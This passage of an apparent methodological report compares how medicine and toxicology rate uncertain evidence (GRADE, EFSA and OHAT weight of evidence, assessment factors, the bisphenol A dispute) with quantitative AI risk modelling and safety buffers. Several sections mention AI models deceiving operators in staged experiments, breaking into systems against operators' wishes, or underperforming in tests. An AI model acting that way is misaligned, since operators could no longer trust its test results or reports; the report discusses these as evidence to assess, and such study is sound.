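The assumption that every woman attends also affects the result. In the models, screening every two years from 40 to 74 reduces breast cancer deaths by 30%. An updated analysis of three Swedish trials found a reduction of 15% (95% confidence interval 2% to 27%) (CancerNetwork, 2024). The gap is probably due in part to some women in such trials not attending, and to the trials not offering screening for 34 years. As with bowel cancer screening, a health ministry has more reason than a patient to rate the models' figure down for indirectness.

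The US Preventive Services Task Force cited both models and observational data in favour of screening women every two years instead of every year. In the observational data, women screened at either interval had similar rates of advanced cancer.

### From a benchmark score to a risk estimate

The research organisation SaferAI has developed a similar method for AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

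1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks, existing lists of these give 560 combinations, so the analysts select a few representative ones.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate these factors without AI, using past incidents and expert review.
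4. Choose a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks for AI systems, that is relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. The computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor from one expert's range and calculates the damage, so the spread of results also reflects disagreement between experts.

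The basic calculation is:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 10 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is $20 million. If AI raises every factor by half, the damage rises to about $101 million, five times as much. Errors multiply in the same way, so experts who overestimate all four factors by half will get a total five times too high. (These figures are invented.)

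An earlier pilot shows how the fifth step works. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts about one stage of an attack. In the scenario, a criminal group has already used fraudulent emails to get into a large company's systems and now needs to create and install malicious software. The organisers told the experts that the group's probability of success without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters.

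The experts then looked at five hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest the AI system could solve and estimated the group's probability of success. They had 15 minutes per puzzle, including discussion. Their estimates were 30–35% with the AI systems of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% with a system that could solve the whole benchmark.

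*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the full method to nine scenarios. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model answer as various cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The leading AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, and published them mainly so that other experts can say where they disagree.

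Few of the inputs to such a model are direct observations:

| Input | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios and their steps | Past attacks, expert advice | Judged |
| Attacks and damage without AI | Incident data, case studies, expert review | Partly observed |
| Benchmark score of an AI system | Tests | Observed |
| Effect of that score on each factor | Human experts or a language model | Judged |
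| Routes to harm outside the scenario's steps | Set to zero | Assumed |

### Where the AI estimates would lose certainty

A GRADE rater would start with the link between benchmark scores and attacks, because the estimated effect of AI depends entirely on it. The evidence for that link is expert judgement, for which Brozek and colleagues give no starting level of certainty. In the pilot, only five experts' estimates remained for the harder puzzles, after two people left early and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question. Most raters would probably give this input a rating of very low certainty. The whole result would then also be rated very low, because a result can be no more certain than its weakest input.

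The remaining checks could not lower the rating further, but they show what is wrong with the estimates and sometimes in which direction:

- *Credibility of the model.* Some experts in the pilot said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had nudged their answers upwards. Other simplifications in the method probably make its estimates too low. It leaves out routes to harm that the analysts did not model, and does not allow for more criminals attacking when success becomes likelier. If an AI system did worse in testing than it could have, every estimate based on its score would be too low.
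- *Indirectness.* The puzzles are tidy and self-contained, while creating real malware involves many connected problems. The results are also indirect for anyone who wants the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, since nine scenarios do not add up to all of it.
- *Inconsistency.* The pilot's experts worked in two groups. For a puzzle that took the fastest team about four hours, three experts in one group settled on 55–60% and the two remaining in the other on 33%. One group thought that solving such puzzles would be a great help to criminals with limited skills, and the other thought that the puzzles said little about real attacks. Because members of each group discussed their answers, the five estimates may amount to only two independent opinions.
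- *Imprecision.* For the claim that a system able to solve the whole benchmark would raise the probability of success above 25%, the range of 40–65% is no problem. For the claim that it would at least double the probability, the range includes the threshold of 50%, so a rater would deduct a level.
- *Publication bias.* AI companies may have risk models that they have not published, and outsiders cannot tell whether the results would differ.

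Estimates from a language model add a risk of double counting, because five answers from one model in five different roles are not five independent opinions. In the nine-scenario study, the language model's answers also showed less uncertainty than the human experts' answers, but a rater should not mistake lower uncertainty for better evidence.

Because the pilot's experts disagreed about what the puzzles show, Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of the same kind would not help. They recommend tests closer to real attacks, such as uplift trials. A benchmark also stops being useful once AI systems can solve all of it, because every later system then gets the same estimate.

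### Checking a model of something that has never happened

Developers of cancer screening models can compare them with decades of patient data. *Estimated US Cancer Deaths Prevented*, which uses models from the same network, describes them as extensively calibrated to data and externally validated, meaning that researchers also compared their results with data from outside the model. But nobody can yet check the forecast for women born in 1980, who will not turn 74 until 2054. Trust in that forecast depends on how well the models reproduced the past and on the assumption that the disease will keep behaving much as it has.

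Models of an AI catastrophe have no past cases to reproduce. The absence of an event sets an upper limit on its probability, as Murray and colleagues point out for biological attacks, but that limit can be high. If an event has not happened in 30 years and its yearly probability was constant, that probability could be nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Researchers can test some parts of a model because many steps of a cyberattack happen often. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before uplift trials begin and comparing them with the results. They also suggest testing models against security companies' records of attacks. One of their scenarios predicts a large increase in ransomware attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data, once AI systems can solve all of a benchmark called BountyBench. The increase should be large enough for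 security companies to notice, so if they saw none, that would be evidence against the model. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI systems and patterns of attack are changing at the same time.

Other checks are weaker. Murray and colleagues sent an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he would notice a serious mistake, but not that the other nine figures were accurate. They also found that their language model's estimates from two different benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. The estimates are therefore consistent, but they could share the same error.

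Even if a model's common steps test well, its rare steps may still be wrong. Data on phishing and ransomware can improve estimates of how often attackers get into a company, but not of how often an attack leads to thousands of deaths. If the second estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, so is the estimate of deaths, however good the rest of the model is. The method is weakest for extreme losses, because experts give a range for the average value of each factor, which does not capture the rare attack that does far more damage than average. Murray and colleagues therefore recommend modelling such cases separately.

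## How do toxicologists combine animal, cell and human evidence?

Toxicologists can rarely test a chemical's harm to humans directly, because nobody may give people a chemical just to see whether it harms them. They rely on substitutes such as animal experiments, tests on cells, and studies of people exposed to the chemical at work or in their food. Combining these studies into one conclusion in a structured way is called weight of evidence. Assessors of AI hazards can rarely test for harm directly either.

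### EFSA's three steps

EFSA's panels must follow guidance from its Scientific Committee. *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach in scientific assessments* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) divides the work into assembling, weighing and integrating the evidence.

Assessors search for studies, select the relevant ones and sort them into lines of evidence, which are groups of similar evidence. They may treat all human studies as one line or separate them by type. This choice matters less than whether assessors can answer the question from each line alone. Two sets of experiments that measure the same quantity can each provide an answer. Data on a chemical's toxicity and on how much of it people eat are complementary, because assessors need both to estimate the risk, so more toxicity studies cannot make up for missing exposure data.

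Assessors then weigh the evidence by three criteria:

- *Reliability* is how close the information is to the truth about whatever the researchers measured. Both bias and random error reduce it.
- *Relevance* is how much the evidence would help to answer the question if it were fully reliable.
- *Consistency* is how compatible the different pieces or lines of evidence are.

A flawless experiment on rats is highly reliable but only partly relevant to people. A survey of factory workers is relevant, but poor exposure records make it unreliable. Hardy and colleagues note that some schemes base reliability ratings largely on whether a laboratory followed official rules of good practice, and less on whether the study was biased. They also argue that lines of evidence on the same question should agree once assessors have allowed for the reliability and relevance of each. If they still disagree,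 the assessors have probably misjudged one of them or overlooked something.

Integrating the evidence means judging how strongly all of it together supports each possible answer. Assessors can use expert judgement, checklists for judging causation, rating schemes or statistics. They can describe intermediate results in words but should state the final conclusion as a probability if possible, as in other EFSA assessments. That probability must also allow for doubts about the weighing itself, such as whether the panel chose a suitable method.

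EFSA's *Updated consumer risk assessment of fluoride in food and drinking water* followed this approach. The assessors judged the studies' relevance during selection and their reliability through a structured check for bias. They then considered whether the results were consistent and whether effects in animals applied to people.

Hardy and colleagues do not prescribe a method, so two panels could follow their guidance faithfully and still give the same rat study different weights. Both would have to document their reasoning, which means an outsider could at least find where they diverged.

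### Appraising individual studies

Before toxicologists can weigh the evidence, someone has to judge each study, often with a questionnaire. Hlisníková and Beronius (2026, *SciRAPepi Tool*) developed one for observational studies of people exposed to chemicals. They asked 37 epidemiologists and risk assessors to try it on four studies and found good consistency on most criteria.

EFSA already has guidance on appraising human studies (Schrenk, Turck and colleagues, 2024) and has been preparing more general guidance at the European Commission's request. After a public consultation from February to April 2026, the drafters extended the new guidance to cover both reliability and relevance, and limited its catalogue of appraisal tools to those EFSA has used, according to the minutes of EFSA's *131st Plenary meeting* (2026). An earlier discussion, recorded in EFSA's *Meeting minutes* (2025), covered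 how to judge the likely direction and size of a study's bias. For AI evidence, such judgements would add the direction of error, which GRADE ratings leave out.

The committee intended to adopt the final version on 23–24 September 2026. Adoption is unconfirmed, and EFSA's web page for the *132nd Plenary meeting of the Scientific Committee* lists no decision. EFSA is also revising the 2017 guidance, so the details of the three steps may change.

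### OHAT's matrix

The Office of Health Assessment and Translation (OHAT), part of the US National Toxicology Program, developed a method whose rules are more fixed. *Systematic Review and Evidence Integration for Literature-Based Environmental Health Science Assessments* (Rooney, Boyles and colleagues, 2014) describes the method, which adapts GRADE to chemicals and divides evidence into three streams: human data, animal data, and other relevant data, such as studies of cells and biological mechanisms.

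For each health effect, raters judge the human and animal streams separately. The starting rating depends on how many of these features a study has:

- The researchers controlled the exposure.
- The exposure came before the effect.
- The researchers measured the effect in individuals, not only as a group average.
- There was a comparison group.

A study with all four features starts at high confidence, one with three at moderate, one with two at low, and one with fewer at very low. Animal experiments normally have all four. A study that follows people over several years usually starts at moderate because the researchers did not assign the exposure, which leaves it with three features. GRADE, by contrast, normally starts observational evidence at low.

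Raters then lower or raise the rating, mostly for the same reasons as in GRADE. Similar results in different species are an additional reason to raise it.

Next, the raters use a matrix to combine the human and animal evidence into a conclusion about whether the chemical is a hazard to people. Strong human evidence makes it a "known" hazard, whatever the animal studies found. Moderate human evidence with strong animal evidence makes it a "presumed" hazard. Weaker combinations make it "suspected" or "not classifiable". Finally, the raters consider the mechanistic data. If these strongly support a link, the conclusion can move up a category, and if they strongly oppose one, it can move down.

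### PFOA and PFOS

In 2016 the National Toxicology Program used this method to assess whether PFOA and PFOS harm the immune system. Manufacturers had used these long-lasting chemicals in products such as non-stick coatings and stain repellents. The main outcome was the antibody response, meaning how strongly the body produces antibodies after exposure to a vaccine or another foreign substance.

One of the human studies, *Serum Vaccine Antibody Concentrations in Children Exposed to Perfluorinated Compounds* (Grandjean et al., 2012), followed 587 children in the Faroe Islands. It compared the levels of the chemicals in their blood at age five with their vaccine antibody levels at age seven. Children with twice the exposure had antibody levels about 49% lower (95% confidence interval 23% to 67%). However, the children's exposure was not assigned at random, so some other difference between their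 families could have contributed.

The assessors reached the same result for both chemicals:

| Evidence on the antibody response | Result for PFOA and PFOS |
|---|---|
| Animal studies | High level of evidence |
| Human studies | Moderate level of evidence |
| Mechanism | Not clearly understood |
| Conclusion | Presumed immune hazard to humans |

The animal experiments made up for part of the weakness in the human studies because researchers had controlled the animals' exposure. The human studies made it less likely that the effect occurred only in laboratory animals. Neither kind of evidence had to be conclusive on its own, because the two had different weaknesses.

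The matrix shows how the assessors got from the ratings to "presumed", but not why that combination of ratings should be called "presumed". Benford and colleagues want assessors to justify fixed tables of this kind. OHAT's categories are conventions. They are not based on a record of how often "presumed" hazards turned out to be real, and they have no probabilities attached.

### Hazard and risk

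A hazard is something that can cause harm in some circumstances. Risk is how likely and how serious that harm is at people's actual exposure. OHAT's conclusion about PFOA and PFOS is about hazard. To protect consumers, regulators also need to know how much is harmful. In 2020 EFSA set a tolerable weekly intake of 4.4 nanograms per kilogram of body weight for PFOA, PFOS and two similar chemicals combined, because of their effects on children's antibodies.

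The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, also assesses hazards. It classifies chemicals, foods, occupations and other exposures by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer:

| IARC group | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans |
| 3 | Not classifiable |

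Two exposures in the same IARC group can carry very different risks, because the groups reflect only the strength of the evidence that an exposure causes cancer. Processed meat and tobacco are both in Group 1 because the evidence is convincing for both. Many news reports compared the two when IARC added processed meat to the group in 2015. According to estimates the World Health Organization quoted at the time, diets high in processed meat caused about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide, while smoking caused about a million.

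Two decisions about the sweetener aspartame caused similar confusion in July 2023. IARC classified it as possibly carcinogenic, and on the same day a separate international committee kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 mg per kilogram of body weight. These conclusions are compatible, because IARC judged whether aspartame might cause cancer at all and the committee judged how much people can safely consume. But someone who heard only "possibly carcinogenic" could easily take it as advice to stop drinking diet soda.

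Agencies can disagree even when they are both judging hazard. In 2015 IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, while EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. They considered partly different evidence, including unpublished industry studies that only EFSA used, and weighed some of the shared evidence differently.

IARC gives mechanistic evidence considerable weight, whether it strengthens or weakens the case that a substance causes cancer. In 2023 it placed PFOA in Group 1 even though it considered the evidence of cancer in people limited. It relied on sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people, including signs of a weakened immune system. Saccharin caused bladder tumours in rats, but researchers found that these depended on conditions in rat urine that do not occur in people, so in 1999 IARC moved saccharin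 from Group 2B to Group 3.

Claims about AI need the same care. A test showing that a model can deceive its operators identifies a hazard. The risk also depends on how often the model meets conditions that lead it to deceive, what it has access to, and whether anyone would notice the deception in time.

### The equivalent streams for AI

Three kinds of AI evidence correspond roughly to the toxicologist's animal, cell and human evidence. One of them, interpretability research, examines a model's internal calculations to find out how it produces its behaviour.

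| Toxicology | AI | Main weakness of the AI evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Animal experiments | Staged experiments on model behaviour | Models may behave differently in real use |
| Mechanistic studies | Interpretability findings | Researchers may misread what an internal pattern does |
| Studies of exposed people | Incidents | There is seldom a comparison group or a count of uneventful uses |

Uplift trials do not fit this scheme well because they are controlled experiments on people. They resemble a trial in which volunteers take a harmless chemical related to a dangerous one.

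Under OHAT's rules, a well-designed staged experiment could start at high confidence because the researchers control the situation, observe each run and can compare it with runs in which they changed one detail. The rating would fall if the setting was too artificial. Incident reports would usually start much lower, although they concern real events.

A hazard could not be classed as "known" on the basis of strong staged experiments and weak incident reports, because that category requires strong evidence from the real world. A catastrophe that has never happened could not be placed in the category until it was too late to prevent. The category could still apply to harms already common enough to study, such as a model giving users false information. Interpretability findings could raise or lower a conclusion. If researchers found that a model deceived its operators only because it was treating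 the scenario as fiction, that might lower the conclusion, as the rat findings did for saccharin.

Hardy and colleagues' distinction between complementary and standalone evidence is also useful for assessing AI hazards. Suppose the claim is that a model will break into a company's computers against its operators' wishes. A capability test shows whether the model could do this, and a staged experiment may show whether it would. An assessor needs both, because more capability tests cannot make up for having no evidence about the model's behaviour.

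### Where the comparison fails

Staged experiments have one advantage over animal studies in that researchers can test the same model the public uses, whereas toxicologists must extrapolate from one species to another. The uncertainty comes instead from the setting, and researchers can reduce it by making the setting more realistic.

But a model, unlike a rat, may behave differently in an experiment because its training data included descriptions of similar ones. Agreement between different models may also be weaker evidence than agreement between species. Models from different companies often learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they may share a response to artificial scenarios that is a poor guide to their behaviour in ordinary use.

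The most important difference is that toxicologists can check their extrapolations against a record of harms in people. *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson et al., 2000) examined 150 drugs known to have harmed people. Animal tests had predicted 71% of the types of harm, while tests in rodents alone had predicted 43% and tests in other animals alone 63%. The tests therefore missed a substantial share of human harms, but using both groups of animals predicted more than using either alone. Because the study included only such drugs, it does not show how often animal tests raise false alarms.

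AI researchers have no comparable record of models whose harmful behaviour was first measured in staged experiments and then counted in ordinary use, at least not for a large set of models. They could start one by publishing the staged results before each release and tracking the same behaviour afterwards, at least for minor forms of deception or rule-breaking. That would take years, and they might still learn little about catastrophes, which could depend on abilities or opportunities that today's models lack.

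Until then, assessors can say that a staged experiment makes a hazard more plausible, but they cannot convert its result into a rate for ordinary runs. Deception in 30% of staged runs might correspond to deception in 3% of ordinary runs or in 0.003%. Toxicologists also have to extrapolate, from animals to people, but they have enough past comparisons to support a numerical factor for doing so.

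## What do chemical regulators do when data are missing?

Toxicologists find a dose that did animals no harm, divide it by a number that is usually 100, and treat the result as an amount that people can consume every day. The divisor is called an assessment factor or uncertainty factor. It lets regulators set a limit when they have no human data, but it doesn't tell them how likely the limit is to protect people.

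### From an animal dose to a human limit

The traditional starting dose is the highest one at which researchers saw no harm. EFSA now prefers a benchmark dose approach, in which assessors fit a curve to the results at all doses, estimate the dose that causes an effect of a chosen size, and use the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval.

Regulators take the highest dose that did not harm animals and divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, then by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The result is the tolerable daily intake per kilogram of body weight. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case, the intake EFSA set for bisphenol A in 2006. The highest harmless dose in studies of rats and mice was 5 mg per kilogram a day. EFSA divided this by 100 to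 get a tolerable intake of 0.05 mg per kilogram a day, or 3.5 mg a day for someone who weighs 70 kg.

Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the factor of 100 in 1954 as a practical rule, without deriving it statistically. In the 1990s toxicologists split each of its two factors of 10 into one part for toxicokinetics (how much of a chemical reaches the tissues and how long it stays there) and one for toxicodynamics (how strongly the tissues react).

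| Difference | Toxicokinetics | Toxicodynamics | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between animals and people | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Among people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

With this split, assessors who have measurements for one part can use them and keep the defaults for the rest.

EFSA has been revising its 2012 guidance on default values. A discussion paper for a UK advisory committee, *Draft guidance on default values and uncertainty factors* (2026), summarises the new draft, which keeps the factor of 100 and also covers other gaps in the data:

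- *Short studies.* Assessors divide by a further 2 if the animals received the chemical for about 90 days instead of most of their lives. For studies of about 28 days they can consider a factor of 6, which comes from the European Chemicals Agency, but only if the study is reliable and covered all the relevant effects.
- *Missing tests.* Assessors should first try to obtain the data. If they can't, they may add a factor, which they must choose and justify case by case.
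- *Harm at every tested dose.* If assessors cannot calculate a benchmark dose either, they choose a factor according to how large the effect was at the lowest dose and how steeply it rose with the dose.
- *Human data.* If the starting dose comes from people, assessors need only the factor of 10 for differences among people.

Suppose that rats showed no harm after 90 days at 60 mg per kilogram a day, and that nobody has tested whether the chemical affects reproduction. (The chemical is invented, and so is the factor of 3 for the missing test.)

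| Reason | Divide by | Remaining dose (mg/kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals to people | 10 | 6 |
| Differences among people | 10 | 0.6 |
| Short study | 2 | 0.3 |
| No reproduction test | 3 | 0.1 |

The overall factor is 600, and the limit is 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, or 7 mg for a 70 kg adult and 1.2 mg for a 12 kg toddler. If measurements later showed that the same dose produces the same blood levels in rats and people, assessors would replace the 4.0 in the first table with 1. The overall factor would fall to 150, and the limit would rise to 0.4 mg per kilogram a day.

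EFSA's Scientific Committee endorsed the draft for public consultation in February 2026 and expected to finish it that summer, according to the minutes of its *Scientific Committee 129th Plenary meeting* (2026). The consultation closed on 14 May. Adoption is unconfirmed, so the 2012 guidance may still apply.

### Is a factor of 100 too cautious?

Multiplying several cautious factors can produce a very cautious result. Suppose two factors of 10 are each large enough for 95% of chemicals, and the true differences they cover are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread on a logarithmic scale. Each factor then lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median of its distribution. Their product, 100, lies √2 × 1.645 = 2.33 standard deviations above the median of the combined distribution, so it is large enough for 99% of chemicals. A third factor of the same kind would raise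 this to 99.8%.

The effect reverses if the factors are too small. If each is enough for only 40% of chemicals, their product is enough for only 36%. The effect would disappear if chemicals with large species differences always had equally large differences among people. The product of two 95% factors would then still cover only 95%.

Whether the factor of 100 is cautious therefore depends on each of its parts, and at least one part adds little caution. Small animals clear many chemicals faster per kilogram of body weight than people do, by roughly the fourth root of the ratio of human to animal body weight. The difference is about 4.1-fold between a 250 g rat and a 70 kg person, so the default of 4.0 is only a typical value. For a 30 g mouse it is about 7-fold, which leaves little of the species factor of 10 to cover differences in how the tissues react.

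The factor also cannot correct for a harm that nobody looked for in the animals. EFSA's draft recommends that an international group of experts evaluate the scientific basis for the factor of 100 and its component factors, more than seventy years after toxicologists began using it. On this evidence, the default is probably cautious for many chemicals, but it is not guaranteed to be cautious for any particular one.

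### Distributions in place of fixed factors

The World Health Organization's chemical safety programme published an alternative in 2014 and updated it in 2018. Assessors first set a protection goal, for instance that no more than 1% of people should suffer an effect of a given size. They then replace each factor with a probability distribution and combine these into a distribution for the human dose that would just meet the goal. From this they can calculate the coverage of any proposed limit, which is the probability that the limit meets the goal. A regulator can then choose a limit with the coverage they want, such as 95%.

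Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) used this method in *Bisphenol A* (2023), starting from two studies in which the chemical reduced sperm counts in rats. The table gives doses in micrograms per kilogram a day. The last column, which is not part of BfR's work, applies the usual factor of 100 and a further factor of 2 because the studies were short.

| Rat study | Starting dose | BfR's confidence interval for the human limit | Starting dose ÷ 200 |
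|---|---|---|---|
| Liu (2013) | 26 | 0.14–39 | 0.13 |
| Srivastava and Gupta (2018) | 50 | 0.20–78 | 0.25 |

BfR averaged the two lower ends and set a tolerable intake of 0.2 micrograms. The default factors would have given the same figure after rounding. This agreement only weakly supports the defaults, since the distributions draw on much the same knowledge of differences between species and among people. Unlike a fixed factor, though, the intervals show that the true safe intake could be far above the limit, because their upper ends are about 280 and 390 times their lower ends. A regulator could use such an interval to decide whether more research would be worth its cost.

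### Substances that nobody has tested

Many untested substances turn up in food in tiny amounts. For these, assessors can use the threshold of toxicological concern, an intake below which a substance of a given type is unlikely to cause harm. To set these thresholds, researchers collected the harmless doses of about 600 tested chemicals and sorted the chemicals into three classes by structure. For each class, they took the dose that was harmless for 95% of the chemicals and divided it by 100.

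| Structural class | Dose harmless for 95% of chemicals (mg/kg a day) | Threshold (micrograms/kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
| I (low concern) | 3.0 | 30 |
| II (intermediate) | 0.91 | 9 |
| III (high concern) | 0.15 | 1.5 |

If people consume 0.5 micrograms per kilogram of an untested class III substance, assessors can conclude that harm is unlikely. At 5 micrograms, they would ask for data on the substance itself. The threshold for substances that might damage DNA is much lower, at 0.0025 micrograms. Assessors do not use the method for some groups of substances, such as metals, proteins and the most potent types of carcinogen.

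The method assumes that the untested substance resembles the tested ones and that the old studies tested for the harms that matter. In July 2026 a preliminary review found that EFSA's 2019 guidance on the method needs revision, according to the minutes of the *Scientific Committee 131st Plenary meeting* (2026).

### The bisphenol A dispute

In 2023 EFSA cut its tolerable intake for bisphenol A by a factor of 20,000, to 1/7,500 of the class III threshold. The table gives doses in nanograms (thousandths of a microgram) per kilogram of body weight per day. From 2015, EFSA's starting doses are human equivalents, which allow for differences in toxicokinetics, while BfR's are the doses the rats received.

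| Assessment | Effect | Starting dose | Overall factor | Tolerable intake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA 2006 | Lower body and organ weights in rats and mice | 5,000,000 | 100 | 50,000 |
| EFSA 2015 (provisional) | Changed kidney weight in mice | 609,000 | 150 | 4,000 |
| EFSA 2021 (draft) | More Th17 cells in mice | 0.93 | 25 | 0.04 |
| EFSA 2023 | More Th17 cells in mice | 8.2 | 50 | 0.2 |
| BfR 2023 | Lower sperm counts in rats | 26,000 and 50,000 | Distributions | 200 |

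Th17 cells are white blood cells that take part in inflammation. In the study EFSA used, researchers gave pregnant mice bisphenol A in their drinking water. The share of Th17 cells in the spleens of their female offspring rose from about 1.2% to 2.1% at the middle dose and 3.2% at the highest.

Between 2015 and 2023, the starting dose fell about 74,000-fold, while the overall uncertainty factor fell to a third of its earlier value. The whole cut in the limit therefore came from the choice of effect and the conversion to human doses.

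#### How the uncertainty analysis set the factor

EFSA used the uncertainty analysis to decide whether the overall factor would be 25 or 50. It had already replaced the toxicokinetic part of the species factor with its conversion to human doses, which left 2.5 × 10 = 25. In the 2021 draft, EFSA considered it about 90% probable that no other effect was more sensitive than the one it had chosen, so it kept the factor at 25.

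The starting dose in the final version was nine times higher, so more effects could occur below it. Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues (2023), in *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, report a 57–73% probability that some other relevant effect occurs below 8.2 nanograms. These figures are averages of expert judgements that differed substantially. The panel added a factor of 2 so that the lowest harmful dose was equally likely to be above or below the adjusted starting dose.

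The 2015 limit also included a factor from an uncertainty analysis. According to the EFSA *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data*, the experts judged that other effects became close to "likely" at about 100,000 nanograms, so they divided the starting dose of 609,000 nanograms by 6.

A factor based on a stated probability is easier to challenge than a conventional 2 or 3. But the panel's choice of 50% was still a value judgement about how much protection was enough, and a target of 90% would have required a larger factor. Rounding then removed part of the extra protection. Dividing 8.2 by 50 gives 0.164, which EFSA rounded up to 0.2, equivalent to using an overall factor of 41. Under the rounding rule in the 2026 draft guidance, the limit would have been 0.16.

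#### The objections

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines and their packaging, rejected the new limit. In a joint report, EFSA and EMA (2023) set out their disagreement, which is about what GRADE calls a surrogate outcome. EMA accepts that the cell counts rose in mice but sees too little evidence that this leads to disease, especially in people. EFSA replies that the cells play a part in inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis and some forms of asthma, and that the evidence as a whole is enough even if no single study shows the whole chain from chemical to illness.

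BfR makes the same objection and adds that there is no agreed standard for the methods used to count the cells. It also criticises the study for keeping the mice in polycarbonate cages, which it considers a possible source of additional bisphenol A. Leist and colleagues, writing for a commission of the German Research Foundation, point out that the raw data are unavailable and that the animals' unspecified feed may have contained soy compounds that affect the same cells.

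The critics also cite a large US research programme that found no immune harm at low doses. EFSA answers that the programme never measured Th17 cells. Leist and colleagues say that the mouse result lacks independent confirmation, but according to the joint report, more recent studies found the effect at similar doses, a claim EMA does not contest.

Rejecting the Th17 result alone would not restore the old limit. Lambré and colleagues also found effects on egg follicles, sperm movement and uric acid, with starting doses up to seven times the one for Th17. Dividing the highest of these doses by an overall factor of 50 would give a limit of just over 1 nanogram, still thousands of times below the 2015 value. The critics therefore have to reject these results too, and they largely do. EMA argues that the follicle and sperm findings do not establish reduced fertility, and BfR considers the uric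 acid studies too weak to use.

Part of the gap between the two 2023 limits comes from toxicokinetics. EFSA divided the mouse dose by 65 to get a human equivalent, while with BfR's middle estimate, the divisor would have been only 1.8. If EFSA had used BfR's figure and changed nothing else, its limit would have been about 6 nanograms instead of 0.2. Both agencies replaced a default with data on the chemical itself, but they still disagreed because they chose different data.

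The critics make a good case that the mouse study is too weak to support a precise limit, but a weaker case that low doses are harmless, because several kinds of study reported changes at those doses. EFSA's calculation could not reflect this intermediate position. A rise in Th17 cells may cause illness only at much higher doses, which would justify a higher limit, but EFSA lacked both the data and the guidance to quantify that adjustment.

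Whether people's actual intake appears safe depends on which limit is used. EFSA's old estimates put adults' intake at 100–400 nanograms per kilogram a day, which is 500 to 2,000 times its 2023 limit but 0.5 to 2 times BfR's limit. EFSA concluded that intake was a health concern for all age groups. BfR declined to judge the risk without newer exposure data because intake had probably fallen.

### Safety buffers for AI models

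A test of an AI model before release, like a 90-day animal study, can miss what appears later. People may find better prompts, connect the model to new tools or train it further, and it may then do things it could not do in the test. Developers can allow for this with a safety buffer, by acting when a model reaches a capability level somewhat below the one they consider dangerous.

Early frameworks expressed part of this allowance in numbers. Anthropic's September 2023 policy called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in efficiency. It also required tests every three months to catch improvements in prompting and tools. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training, with warning tests that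 would leave an adequate buffer. Both companies have since replaced these versions.

Such numbers resemble assessment factors in that developers chose them by judgement. But toxicologists divide a dose by the factor and compare the result directly with people's exposure. Effective compute is only an input to training, so a fourfold increase might barely change a model's ability to exploit software flaws, or might raise it past the dangerous level.

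A better scale would measure the ability itself, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. To calibrate a buffer on that scale, researchers would need three kinds of data for many models:

- the model's result in the developer's test before release;
- its best result a year or so later, after skilled people had tried new prompts, tools and further training;
- the effort behind each result, since a careless first test would exaggerate the later improvement.

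Dividing the later result by the earlier one gives a ratio for each model. Suppose, as an invented example, that the ratio was at most 4 for 95% of models. A developer that considered eight-hour tasks dangerous would then act when a model could complete two-hour tasks. With 40 models, only about two would have ratios above 4, so the factor of 4 would be very uncertain.

Separate ratios for prompts, tools and training would help explain the improvement, but multiplying them assumes they are independent. If a model benefits more from tools after further training, a buffer calculated this way would be too small. The record could also understate how much a model can be improved, because people tend to stop working on a model once a better one appears. Independent teams could reduce this problem by continuing to improve a sample of older models.

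Chemical regulators can often choose a very large factor to be safe, but AI developers cannot. Dividing eight hours by 100 gives about five minutes, and a buffer that large would flag almost every recent model. Developers can use a smaller buffer if they test more often and can still restrict the model when a new test goes badly. If people can download the model, the buffer has to cover every improvement anyone might make later.

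## When does weak evidence justify a strong recommendation?

Chemical regulators build caution into a limit by dividing a dose by 100 or more, whereas GRADE panels consider caution only after they have rated the certainty of the evidence, when they decide what to recommend. A panel can therefore rate the certainty of the evidence as very low and still make a strong recommendation. GRADE's guidance allows this in only five situations, but panels do it much more often than the guidance allows.

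### What makes a recommendation strong

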